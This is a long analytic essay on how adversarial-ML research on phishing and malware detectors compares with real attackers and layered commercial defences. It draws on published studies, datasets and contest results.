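A study of the last layer alone would report a success rate of 30 per cent, 37 times the rate for the whole system. The numbers are invented, but readers overestimate the risk to a system in the same way whenever a paper tests one of several layers and they take the result as the risk to the whole.

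The calculation depends on independence. In general, the share that passes is

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

where P(2 | 1) is the share of attempts past layer 1 that also pass layer 2, and so on. If all four layers miss exactly the same attempts, the last three terms equal 1 and the full 30 per cent gets through. The extra layers then add nothing.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 attempts come from skilled attackers, who pass each layer 90 per cent of the time, and 8,000 come from careless attackers, who pass each layer 15 per cent of the time. Each layer tested alone still lets through 30 per cent of all attempts.

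| Attempts left out of 10,000 | Independent failures | Skilled and careless attackers | Identical failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After layer 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| After layer 2 | 900 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| After layer 3 | 270 | 1,485 | 3,000 |
| After layer 4 | 81 | 1,316 | 3,000 |

About 13 per cent of attempts now succeed, and all but four of these 1,316 successes come from skilled attackers. The last layer would let through 30 per cent of attempts if it faced all of them, but it lets through 89 per cent of those that reach it.

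Facebook's layers use different evidence, so they should be less likely to fail in the same way. For example, altering an image's pixels doesn't make a fake account look genuine. But a patient person who posts by hand from a hijacked account might pass the first three layers, because they all detect signs of low-effort, large-scale abuse.

DEC's results suggest that failures do overlap, and that accounts that get past one defence are harder for the next to catch. At 95 per cent precision, DEC found 98.1 per cent of the abusive accounts in a random sample that included accounts other systems had caught, compared with 50 per cent in a sample of accounts that had passed early checks. The samples contained different shares of abusive accounts, which affects this comparison, but AUC, which doesn't depend on that share, also fell, from 0.981 to 0.90.

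An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.81 per cent chance of success, 86 independent attempts would give a better than even chance of getting at least one through. Limits on automation and account bans therefore protect the content classifier even when they don't improve its accuracy.

### Layered systems elsewhere

A layered defence can do well on average and still fail against particular attackers, as happened in a 2020 malware-detection contest. The winning defence combined signatures of known malware, a machine-learning model, and a layer meant to catch attackers who probed it with queries. Apruzzese and colleagues report that it stopped 77 per cent of the malware submitted. But the winning attackers got all their samples past it and every other detector, mainly by embedding the malware inside another program.

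Layers can also make a system weaker if they rely on each other. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) studied deployed Microsoft systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. They found that vulnerabilities often came from the program logic that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models had to process data they were never designed for, and a malicious input could then compromise the whole system.

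The multiplication in the example above doesn't apply to such a system because it assumes that every layer can block an attempt on its own. A later model that relies on an earlier one's output may be unable to correct an error in that output. Testing a single model could then underestimate the risk, because it would miss faults in the connections between models.

Evtimov and colleagues also found evidence that surrounding defences help. Attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew the software and models perfectly. The team therefore suggests that a system stop processing a user's inputs after several suspicious ones, and that developers add models that check each other. The team doesn't name the product or give success rates, so outsiders can't tell how large these effects were.

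A second account from Microsoft comes from a red team, a group that attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) calls access control and permissions the most significant protection for systems that use machine learning. This agrees with the Facebook description, whose first three layers are mostly familiar security practices, although Anderson also co-wrote that description.

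But Anderson also warns that outside security products, awareness of attacks on machine learning is low and protection is close to nonexistent. Facebook has fought spammers for years and has the resources for four layers. If a company puts a single model online with few controls around it, its system is much closer to those in typical research papers, and laboratory results may be more relevant to it than to Facebook.

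## A commercial phishing detector and an evasion contest

Many commercial and academic phishing detectors examine pictures of web pages, so the two kinds look fairly similar. Phishing also offers some rare evidence about real attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a security company's logs for pages that someone might have altered to evade its detector. They also analysed a contest in which participants tried to get phishing pages past seven other detectors.

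### The commercial detector and its academic relatives

The company's detector is an ensemble of image classifiers, each with its own task, such as matching a logo to a brand, comparing a web page's appearance with that of other pages, or finding input forms. The system scores how likely the page is to be phishing and uses the score to block or allow it. When the score is uncertain, human analysts examine the page, and their answers help improve the system.

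An attacker sees almost none of this. To find out whether a page evaded the detector, they would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit their own page, and wait to see whether it appeared on the blocklist.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Phishpedia*, describe a well-known academic detector that works in three steps:

1. A neural network finds the logos and input boxes in a screenshot and picks the most likely logo.
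2. A second network turns that logo into 2,048 numbers and compares them with the stored logos of 181 brands.
3. If the similarity is above 0.83 and the page's web address doesn't belong to the matching brand, Phishpedia reports phishing.

*VisualPhishNet* (2019) presents a different design that compares whole screenshots. Liu, Lin and colleagues, in *Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics*, also check whether the page asks for a password or similar details. In a field test, their detector, PhishIntention, found a similar number of phishing pages to the best earlier detector but raised 139 false alarms, compared with 1,033.

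All three resemble parts of the commercial system, but none includes an analyst. Phishpedia lets a page through if its logo scores 0.82, while the commercial system might send a similarly borderline page to an analyst.

Academic detectors also depend heavily on well-maintained brand lists. In the original tests, Phishpedia caught 87.1 per cent of about 29,500 phishing pages. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested it on 451,514 phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023, and it caught 61 per cent. When they added newer versions of the logos and counted only pages imitating listed brands, the figure rose to 88 per cent. VisualPhishNet caught about 40 per cent whichever list they used.

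So most of Phishpedia's decline came from missing brands and old logos, which a company could fix without changing the architecture. Phishpedia also flagged 16.2 per cent of legitimate pages in the new test, while the original results imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.6 per cent. The new figure is rather uncertain because the 2,500 legitimate pages were monthly snapshots of only 100 websites.

### Altered pages in the company's logs

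Apruzzese and colleagues looked at the 40 websites that phishing pages imitated most often in July 2022. The detector processed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers checked the uncertain screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after about 4,600 screenshots.

The other 4,500 or so were hard for the detector to classify because they differed from its training data, for example by having a new logo or a background that changed often. Even among all the pages that were hard to classify, only about 2 per cent looked like possible attempts to evade the detector.

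The alterations on the 100 pages were simple, and some pages had more than one. The most common were a restyled company name (25 pages), a blurred logo (23) and cropping (20). The company's name was missing from 16 pages and the logo from 13, while 12 had a different logo and 11 a stretched one. Changes to forms, backgrounds or login wording were less common. Many of these alterations make it harder for software to read the text in an image, a tactic phishers have used for decades.

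Lin and colleagues had argued that phishing pages without a logo are unlikely to succeed, since users may not know which password to enter. Only 70 of the 5,000 phishing pages they examined had no logo. Pages without logos make up a higher share of the logs, partly because of selection, as a detector that relies on logos will be uncertain about pages without them. The logs don't record whether anyone fell for these pages.

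Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the attackers probably didn't compute gradients, but say they can't be certain. An attacker could blur a logo by guesswork or because an algorithm had found that blurring lowers the score. The screenshot might look the same either way, so only the attacker would know for sure. The paper's title, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", is therefore stronger than its evidence.

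Selecting pages the detector was uncertain about is a more serious limitation. A fully successful adversarial example makes the detector confident that a phishing page is harmless, so the page never reaches an analyst. Suppose that attackers make simple alterations to 1,000 pages and use gradients on another 100, and that the detector is uncertain about 30 per cent of the first group but only 2 per cent of the second, because it confidently classifies most of the second group as harmless. Analysts would then see 300 simple alterations and two gradient-based ones, a ratio of 150 to 1, although the true ratio is 10 to 1.

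These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The researchers also picked the 100 pages by eye, so they could have missed changes too small for a person to notice.

Ji and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting with pages that other organisations had reported as phishing, so they could examine pages that a detector had missed completely. They reviewed 1,000 misses from each of six detectors by hand. Among Phishpedia's misses, 73.6 per cent had visible differences from the logos or pages in its reference set, most often an outdated logo. An outdated logo isn't always a deliberate trick, since the attacker may have copied an old page.

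In the other 26.4 per cent, the logo looked much like the real one. Ji and colleagues examined 206 of these cases more closely and found that 190 had similarity scores between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. They suggest that some attackers may be adjusting logos to stay just below the threshold. This is possible, but the scores are weak evidence for it, because every page in the sample had escaped detection and so had to score below the threshold. Ordinary differences in size or image quality could also produce scores just below it.

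### Ten pages against seven detectors

The contest shows more clearly how people attack a detector, because the organisers recorded what the teams submitted and when. It ran for 42 days from 6 August 2021. Security practitioners gave the contestants ten phishing pages as HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display a page. Contestants had to change the code so that each page looked the same but evaded seven detectors. They couldn't inspect the detectors, but each query returned a probability that the page was phishing. A probability below 0.1 counted as an evasion, so getting all ten pages past all seven detectors earned the perfect score of 70.

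Four teams reached 70, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they had used.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission | Known team size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1st | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 | 2 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 | – |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 | 1 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 | – |

The top three teams used few queries. Each page submission sent one query to each of the seven detectors, so submitting all ten pages once took 70 queries. The winners used fewer than five times that number.

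The third-placed contestant did best by time, working alone and finishing on day 12. The two winners, both from the security company Kaspersky, finished on day 42. If everyone worked from the first day, that is 12 person-days against 84, a ratio of seven (Apruzzese and colleagues give eight). The true ratio may be much smaller, because nobody recorded working hours and the winners said they had waited to see how others did.

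Which attack is better depends on how much work it is worth doing to avoid a query. The winners used 288 fewer queries than the third-placed contestant but spent up to 72 more person-days. At 72 extra person-days, their attack is better only if avoiding one query is worth more than a quarter of a person-day. If the winners worked only from day 31, they spent about 22 person-days, and the threshold falls to about a thirtieth of a person-day. Avoiding a query could be worth that much if each one risks getting the attacker banned, but this is unlikely if queries are free.

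The fourth team may have used the least human effort. It made almost 10,000 queries, but Apruzzese and colleagues think it automated most of the work. A paper that compared attacks only by number of queries would rank this one far behind the others, even though it might suit a criminal with a fast computer and little expertise.

The public leaderboard also influenced the results. From day 12, every team knew it had to use fewer than 608 queries to win. The winners said they had first considered copying a detector, which takes many queries, but gave up the idea when they saw a perfect score achieved with 343 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account because the winners had made their first submission ten days before that score appeared. Seven hours after it appeared, the winners submitted nine pages that evaded every detector. Without the leaderboard, the teams might have used more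 queries and less time.

The contest results are a poor guide to how easily attackers can evade the commercial detector. The contest detectors read HTML, and the rules required each page to keep its appearance. A detector that reads screenshots would receive almost the same image before and after a contestant's changes, so a perfect score in the contest is weak evidence that the same pages would evade it. The contestants also got an exact probability after each query, which the company's attackers don't get.

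### Why gradients may matter little

The practical argument against focusing on gradients is that an attacker who can get through by blurring a logo has little reason to build a surrogate model and compute an adversarial example. In a 2022 Twitter exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the optimisation takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable trace. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale.

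Battista Biggio, who studies attacks on machine learning, replied that such attacks can still reveal blind spots, and that his work had never claimed to defeat a complete antivirus system. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two were discussing different threats. Berlin had mass attacks in mind, while research papers often assume a careful attacker who sends only a few inputs.

Tests by Ji and colleagues support the idea that simple changes are often enough to evade detection. They put altered logos on screenshots of 110 brands' pages and paired them with lookalike web addresses. Phishpedia caught 67.7 per cent of the pages with unaltered logos. It caught 58.7 per cent when the logos had small computed changes, including ones made with the fast gradient sign method and PGD, but only 53 per cent when the changes were visible. With no logo, it caught 11.4 per cent. The comparison isn't entirely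 fair, because only the computed changes had to be hard to notice, and a victim might become suspicious of a page without a logo.

Attackers can also keep a page from reaching the detector. In *PhishDecloaker*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues studied phishing sites that use CAPTCHAs to block automated scanners. In a 30-day field study, their tool for getting past the CAPTCHAs helped them find 7.6 per cent more phishing sites. A more robust classifier would still miss these sites, because it would never receive their pages.

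Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the cost argument into a formula. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are adversarial attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, the robust model is worth having when

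z < A × p

If the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, robust training must lower accuracy by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Robust training is also more expensive because it can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should improve ordinary accuracy and manage attacks by other means, such as changing the system around the model.

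The result changes if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. Let k be the ratio of the two costs. Their equation then gives a break-even loss of

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss for the same 95 per cent accurate model and 1 per cent attack rate rises from 0.95 to about 8.7 percentage points. A bank that loses a large sum to each successful fraud could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from a company whose model recommends films.

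The formula also requires a value for p, which the phishing logs can't provide for gradient-based attacks. This value isn't fixed either, because attackers may have more reason to try complicated tricks if a company blocks the simple ones.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, apply the practical argument to software that looks for attacks in network traffic. They reviewed papers published since 2022 and mapped out the steps that an attacker would need to take. Outsiders normally can't see such a detector's output, which rules out query-based attacks.

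Attackers also have to change real traffic, while researchers in many papers directly change the numbers that the model reads. An attacker might enlarge one packet to raise the maximum packet length, but this can also change the average length and other features. The altered traffic must still carry out the attack, and the change must survive the detector's preprocessing. elShehaby and Matrawy also found that regularly retraining the model on recent data, even without adversarial examples, can make gradient-based attacks less effective, since an attack computed against an earlier version may fail against the current one.

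This is a good argument that such attacks are difficult, but it adds no observations of what attackers do. For those, elShehaby and Matrawy cite the 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues. The evidence from real phishing pages is also getting old. The company's logs date from 2022, and Ji and colleagues' collection of pages ends in July 2023. Attackers' methods may have changed since then, especially as AI tools make it easier to write code.

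### Why researchers still test the worst case

Testing a defence against a gradient-based attacker with perfect knowledge can be useful even if no such attacker exists. If the defence holds against someone who knows everything about the model, it should also hold against someone who knows less. A defence that works only while its design stays secret may fail after a leak. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed with a reviewer of their paper who made this point, but they thought it unfair to reject a paper that models a realistic attacker just because that attacker lacks perfect knowledge.

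elShehaby and Matrawy take both positions in the space of two months. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, again call these attacks impractical against real intrusion detectors, yet use them to test about 2,200 model configurations. They reason that a design which resists such a generous threat model should do even better in practice. A network with one hidden layer and 30 features kept the attack success rate below 30 per cent under the largest changes they tested. Deeper networks with adversarial training and all 123 features had rates above 50 per cent.

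This reasoning works only if the test really is the worst case. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of the small network's success to gradient masking, in which the gradient is zero or otherwise useless to the attacker. Phishpedia uses the same idea deliberately. In some layers, Lin and colleagues replaced a smooth slope with a staircase,

f(x) = max(0, α · ⌈x/α⌉)

where α is the size of each step and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The staircase is flat except at its jumps, so its gradient is either zero or infinite. This disrupts attacks that follow the gradient, but the inputs that fool the model may still exist. An attacker could look for them on a surrogate without the staircase, or use queries. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the researchers' attack couldn't find the weakness.

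Worst-case testing is also useful because companies may not notice a successful attack. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The low counts may mean that such attacks are rare, or that they go unnoticed, since no one reports a phishing page they haven't recognised. Even the missed pages that Ji and colleagues studied were ones that someone had eventually identified.

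Researchers have also shown that gradient-based attacks can work against a production system, Gmail's file-type classifier. A company therefore can't dismiss these attacks as purely academic, but the evidence from phishing suggests that it should deal with blurred logos and outdated brand lists first.

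## Windows malware detection and the data researchers can obtain

A phishing page has to be online to work, so outsiders can collect such pages by the hundred thousand, as Ji and colleagues did. Windows malware is harder to study from outside a security company. A detector has to learn from harmless programs as well as harmful ones, and most harmless programs belong to someone who hasn't agreed to share them. Usually, only the company whose antivirus product was running on a victim's computer has a record of what a program did there. These limits affect which models academics build and how good those models appear to be.

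### What security companies hold

Antivirus products send their makers telemetry, which can include suspicious files and records of what those files did. Joyce, Zak and colleagues explain in *EMBER2024* (2025) that large security companies use this telemetry to collect malware while it is spreading, and exchange files under sharing agreements. Harang and Rudd, who worked on *SOREL-20M* (2020) at Sophos, say in that paper that commercial models are trained on tens to hundreds of millions of files.

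Companies also see how common a file is and how fast it spreads, which a researcher cannot learn by downloading one copy. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, used records from one antivirus company's customers in over 100 countries. A few of the malicious files had more than 400 records, each from a separate infection. On average, a malicious file produced 67 per cent of its records within 24 hours of first appearing.

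Reliable labels are also hard to obtain. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, point out that labelling new malware requires either an expert to work out by hand what the code does or a slow run in an isolated test environment, and that neither scales. A company can pay analysts to examine the hardest cases. Academics usually rely on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products, and count a file as malware if enough products flag it. A model trained on these labels learns to reproduce the products' classifications, including any mistakes the products share.

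Academics can't easily get the data that companies have, for several reasons. Copyright prevents the sharing of harmless programs, and EMBER's creators write that they still can't legally include these programs in their datasets. VirusTotal charges for the access researchers need to download files, and an independent researcher may be unable to afford a commercial feed of new malware. Behaviour records raise privacy problems because they list what happened on customers' computers. According to Kaya and colleagues, collecting these records on a large scale takes a telemetry system, a large user base and a permissive user agreement, which researchers typically lack. Companies also keep their data and designs secret. Harang and Rudd complain that most malware models have been tested only on private data, which makes progress hard to measure.

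### Three public datasets

Security companies have helped fill the gap. Endgame, now part of Elastic, released EMBER in 2018, and Sophos and ReversingLabs released SOREL-20M in 2020. EMBER's creators also helped build EMBER2024.

| | EMBER | SOREL-20M | EMBER2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 1.1 million | 19.4 million | 3.2 million |
| Period | 2017 | January 2017 to April 2019 | September 2023 to December 2024 |
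| Formats | Windows programs | Windows programs | Windows, Android and Linux programs, PDF documents |
| Labels | Number of antivirus products that flag the file (300,000 files have no label) | The companies' own, from several sources, with tags for behaviour | Number of antivirus products that flag the file, with tags for family, behaviour and more |
| Original files | Not included | 9.9 million malicious files, disarmed so that they won't run; no harmless files | Not included, but code to download them with VirusTotal access |

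All three datasets provide extracted features, the measured properties that a model takes as input. In the version that most studies use, EMBER describes each program with 2,381 numbers, which represent features such as its imported functions, header properties and byte statistics. EMBER2024 uses 2,568. These features are tabular data, which suits gradient-boosted trees. *EMBER* (2018) reports that boosted trees with default settings outperformed MalConv, the best-known alternative.

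MalConv, which Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, introduced, is a neural network that reads the bytes of the file directly. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) describes how it works:

1. It takes up to two megabytes of the file, cutting off longer files and filling up shorter ones.
2. It turns each byte into a short list of numbers that it has learned in training.
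3. It divides the file into blocks of 500 bytes, about 4,000 for a file of full length, and applies 128 learned filters to each block.
4. It keeps only the strongest response to each filter and uses these 128 values to decide whether the file is malware.

MalConv learns from a file's raw bytes, which saves researchers the work of designing features, but they need the original files to train it, not just EMBER's features. The files for EMBER's second edition take up 1.1 terabytes, according to *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021), and researchers have to get them through VirusTotal.

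SOREL-20M includes malicious files but no harmless ones. The malicious files can help researchers design new features, but to train a detector they must find harmless files elsewhere. Sophos disarmed the malware by setting two fields in each file's header to zero, so a network trained on these files and ordinary programs could score well just by checking for the zeros. Harang and Rudd acknowledge that the lack of harmless files makes it harder to compare models that use new features.

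Researchers who assemble their own collections have a similar problem. In *RS-Del* (2023), a study of defences for byte-reading models, the malware in one dataset came from a public archive and the harmless programs came from a virtual machine, where every file was assumed to be harmless. A model trained on such data might learn to recognise which collection a file came from instead of whether it is malicious.

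Companies have fewer of these difficulties. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) describes an eight-layer byte-reading network, deeper than MalConv, that the antivirus company Avast built and trained on 20 million of its own files. Academics still pursue the approach, and *Bytes to Threats* (2026) uses transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. But boosted trees on extracted features are the easier choice for researchers without a large collection of files.

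The size of a dataset also limits what a test can measure. An antivirus product scans huge numbers of harmless files, so even one false alarm in 1,000 may be too many. EMBER's test set has 100,000 harmless files, so a model with that false-alarm rate would flag about 100 of them. At one in 10,000, it would flag about ten, too few to rank similar models reliably. SOREL-20M has 2.8 million harmless test files, so the same rates would produce about 2,800 and 280 false alarms.

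### Features and real files

Researchers who have only features may produce input numbers that no working program has, the same problem faced by those who alter a network detector's input numbers instead of real traffic. Li and colleagues tested a Windows detector that its developers update regularly as malware changes. PGD, applied directly to the detector's input numbers, fooled it every time, while MalGuise, an attack that alters real programs, succeeded in 13 per cent of cases. Adversarial training could greatly reduce either rate, but only against the attack used in training. Defences built against PGD offered no protection against MalGuise. A researcher who had only features might therefore choose a defence that doesn't protect against altered programs.

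### Malware that every product missed

EMBER2024 includes a challenge set that resembles the harder part of a security company's work. It contains 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal flagged at first, but that at least five unrelated products flagged on a rescan 30 or more days later.

Joyce and colleagues tested boosted trees on these files, using a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. The trees scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.572 on the challenge set. This score tends to fall when malware makes up less of the test. Half of the ordinary test set was malware, while the challenge files were mixed with 303,000 harmless ones. However, the trees scored 0.899 on 2,709 files from malware families missing from their training data, mixed with the same harmless files. Malware was even rarer in that test, so rarity can't explain the low score on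 the challenge set.

Some files therefore seem to be hard for both the trees and the commercial products to classify. The academic model resembles the products more here than one would expect from its simple design, perhaps partly because its labels came from them.

### Test environments and customers' machines

All the models so far examine a file without running it, which is called static analysis. Dynamic analysis means running the program and observing what it does. Most academic studies of dynamic analysis do this in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records the program's actions. An antivirus product on a customer's computer can't wait for a sandbox, so it has to classify the program from its behavior on that computer.

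Kaya and colleagues measured how much this matters. They used around a million records from customers' computers, dating from January to July 2018 and covering about 900 malicious and 25,000 harmless programs. Users had run these programs because the company's earlier defences had failed to classify them. For comparison, the team collected records of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 harmless programs from two commercial sandboxes. It then trained three kinds of neural network from earlier papers. The table gives the results for the one that did best on customers' machines, a network that counts short sequences of actions. Each figure is the share of malware it detected while flagging 1 per cent of harmless programs.

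| Training data | Test data | Malware detected |
|---|---|---:|
| First sandbox | First sandbox | 95.0% |
| First sandbox | Second sandbox | 70.4% |
| First sandbox | Customers' machines | 16.7% |
| Customers' machines | Customers' machines | 49.5% |

The test set from customers' machines had about 400 malicious and 8,100 harmless programs. The sandbox-trained model would catch about 70 of the malicious ones and raise about 80 false alarms. The model trained on customers' data would catch about 200 with the same number of false alarms.

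Part of the drop comes from which programs are tested. As at Facebook, earlier defences have already removed the easy cases. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the sandbox test to contain the same mix of malware families as the customers' data, detection fell from 93.2 to 63.2 per cent, although the model and the sandbox stayed the same. The starting figure is slightly below 95 because the team selected the models differently. Detection on customers' machines was 16.7 per cent, a further 46.5 percentage points lower.

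Much of the rest probably comes from the environment. Records of the Opera browser's software were nearly identical within a sandbox but very different from one customer's machine to the next. The launcher for the Roblox game platform started a game on some customers' machines, but never in either sandbox. The models also learned accidental clues. One file name appeared in 9 per cent of the first sandbox's training records, always with malware, because of how that sandbox was set up. On customers' machines, the name was rare and never appeared with malware. Some malware also stops early when it detects a sandbox, so the models learned to treat very short records as suspicious.

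Researchers often discard files on which antivirus products disagree, which can raise a model's measured detection rate. Kaya and colleagues counted a file as borderline if between one and 19 products flagged it, and 27.7 per cent of the customers' test files were borderline. Without those files, the model trained on customers' data would have detected 66.9 per cent of malware instead of 49.5 per cent. EMBER2024 also leaves out files that couldn't be clearly labelled, so scores on it may be too high.

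These figures cover only programs that had already passed the commercial product's other defences, so they aren't the product's overall detection rates. They probably overstate the models' performance a little, because the team used the test data to pick the best versions. But the model trained on customers' data had only about 500 malicious programs to learn from, and a company with more could do better. Technical improvements helped much less than better data. The team's best methods raised the sandbox-trained model's figure from about 17 to 22 per cent, and the customer-trained model's from about 49 to 52.

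### A detector with three components

Kaya and colleagues could find fewer than a tenth of the original files for their records, so they couldn't run the earlier static stages or test a whole detector. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a whole detector, OBELISK, from public parts. They based its design on what companies such as Microsoft and Kaspersky disclose about their products.

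OBELISK has three levels:

1. Signatures identify known malware, and a list of known Windows files identifies harmless programs.
2. Gradient-boosted trees read EMBER features and estimate the probability that the file is malware.
3. An emulator, which imitates Windows, runs the program, and a transformer called Nebula reads the record of its behaviour.

Data access also shaped this design. Ponte and colleagues needed the original files because they had to run them, and larger datasets required paid access to VirusTotal. They trained OBELISK on about 100,000 files, mostly from a collection that a security company gathered in 2022.

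The third level, emulation, is by far the slowest, taking about 8.1 seconds per file compared with about 0.26 seconds for extracting features. In the standard version, the trees can stop malware but can't clear a file, so every harmless program that isn't on the list goes to the emulator. This version takes at least four seconds per file on average.

The faster versions use a second threshold. If p is the trees' estimate that a file is malware and δ is a small number, then

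- p ≤ δ means that the file is harmless;
- p ≥ 1 − δ means that it is malware;
- any other value sends the file to the emulator.

With the largest δ in the study, about 0.037, the trees clear a file scored at 2 per cent and block one scored at 98 per cent, while a file scored at 50 per cent goes to the emulator. Ponte and colleagues tried 12 values of δ in three versions of the system. In most cases, these versions were about ten times faster than the standard one. The version that was quickest to train detected about 96 per cent of malware, with a false alarm rate of about 1 per cent. Accuracy fell when more files reached the emulator, because Nebula was less accurate than the trees.

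The resource-intensive level looks more useful under attack than on ordinary files, where it seems to add almost nothing. Ponte and colleagues altered 700 malicious files to simulate attackers with different knowledge of the system, and counted an attack as successful if any of several altered versions of a file got through. The standard version was the most robust or tied for most robust. The version that was quickest to train was among the weakest, for two reasons. Files that the trees confidently misclassified as harmless never reached Nebula, and Nebula stopped almost none of the attacks that did reach it because it had trained on only 3,373 records, compared with 67,611 in the standard version.

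For the comparison with a single model, Ponte and colleagues computed attacks against boosted trees alone and then tried them on the whole system. In the standard version of the attacks, signatures stopped about 75 per cent of the altered files. A test of the trees alone would have missed this protection. When the attacker knew the signatures and avoided them, the share fell to about 25 per cent. How far a single-model test underestimates a system's robustness therefore depends on what the attacker knows.

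The 75 per cent may be high. The signatures date from April 2025, three years after the test malware, so analysts may have written some of them after studying that same malware. A company has no such signatures when it first receives a new file. The attacks also targeted only the first two levels, and Ponte and colleagues expect that an attacker who targeted the complete system would do at least as well. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is also lenient, since Joyce and colleagues say that many malware-detection tasks need a rate below 0.1 per cent.

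### Academic models against antivirus products

Researchers can also use an academic model to create altered files and then test those files on commercial products. The academic model is usually either boosted trees or MalConv. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) describes how Endgame trained boosted trees and a version of MalConv on EMBER and released both publicly. Although Endgame is a security company, it released these models as research baselines.

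*MAB-Malware* (2020) presents an attack of the same name that succeeded on 97.72 per cent of files against MalConv and 74.4 per cent against the boosted trees. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) used that attack and a new one against a boosted-tree model, then tested the altered files on leading antivirus products. Against those products, the success rates were 2.61 per cent for MAB-Malware and 2.31 per cent for the new attack, far below the rates against the boosted trees.

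Other attacks give different results, so this finding is weaker evidence than it seems that products are much safer than academic models. The table combines studies because few report comparable figures for both.

| Attack | Success against academic models | Success against commercial products |
|---|---|---|
| MAB-Malware | 97.72% (MalConv), 74.4% (boosted trees) | 2.61% |
| Gym-malware | Lowest of three attacks | 44.11% on average over nine products |
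| MalGuise | 13% (regularly updated detector) | Over 30% against four of five products |

The Gym-malware average comes from *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023). Gym-malware was the most successful attack against every product in that study, with rates from 19.02 to 67.23 per cent. The MalGuise figures come from Li and colleagues for the academic detector and from *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) for the products.

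The most effective attack against academic models may not be the most effective against commercial products. In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, a version of the new attack that made its changes at random did poorly against academic models. Against the products, it had an average evasion rate of 11.65 per cent and beat both of the more sophisticated attacks every time. A company that used academic results to decide which attacks to prioritise could have chosen the wrong ones.

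These rates are hard to compare, mainly because MAB-Malware could learn from the academic models' responses, while the 2.61 per cent is for files made to fool a different model. The difference therefore reflects both the products' robustness and the difficulty of transferring attacks between models. Repeated testing against a product is also slow, so the MalGuise study gave the products only 1,000 files.

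The targets also differ, and a product's verdict doesn't show which component caught the file. The products' false-alarm rates are unknown, whereas researchers can set an academic model to flag a chosen share of harmless files, such as 1 per cent. Setting a model to flag more files would catch more altered malware without making the model better at telling malware from harmless files.

The success rate also depends on which files researchers count. *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (2023) excludes files that a product missed before they were altered. If a product misses 200 of 1,000 malicious files, and alteration gets another 80 past it, the success rate is 80 out of 800, or 10 per cent, although 28 per cent of the malware now gets through. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of alteration, but each product's rate covers a different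 set of files. The products are also not always independent of each other. The same study chose ten products but reported results for nine, because two from one company gave identical results.

Antivirus products also change after a test. Every file in EMBER2024's challenge set initially evaded all the products on VirusTotal, but at least five later flagged it. A published academic model, by contrast, stays fixed. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still uses boosted trees trained on EMBER's 2018 edition, so its altered files are tested against a detector whose training data includes no malware from the eight years since.

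## Reproducibility and publication incentives

An academic malware detector that never changes does not represent a current antivirus product well, but a fixed target is useful in an experiment. Researchers therefore design their own models both because they can control them and because they lack access to commercial ones. Their choice is also affected by how conferences judge papers and how companies guard their systems.

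### What control over a model allows

Suppose an attack fools a commercial image service on 60 per cent of inputs in March and 40 per cent in June. The company may have retrained the model, added a filter or changed the preprocessing, and an outsider can't tell which. A researcher who designed their own model can save its parameters in March and attack the same model in June.

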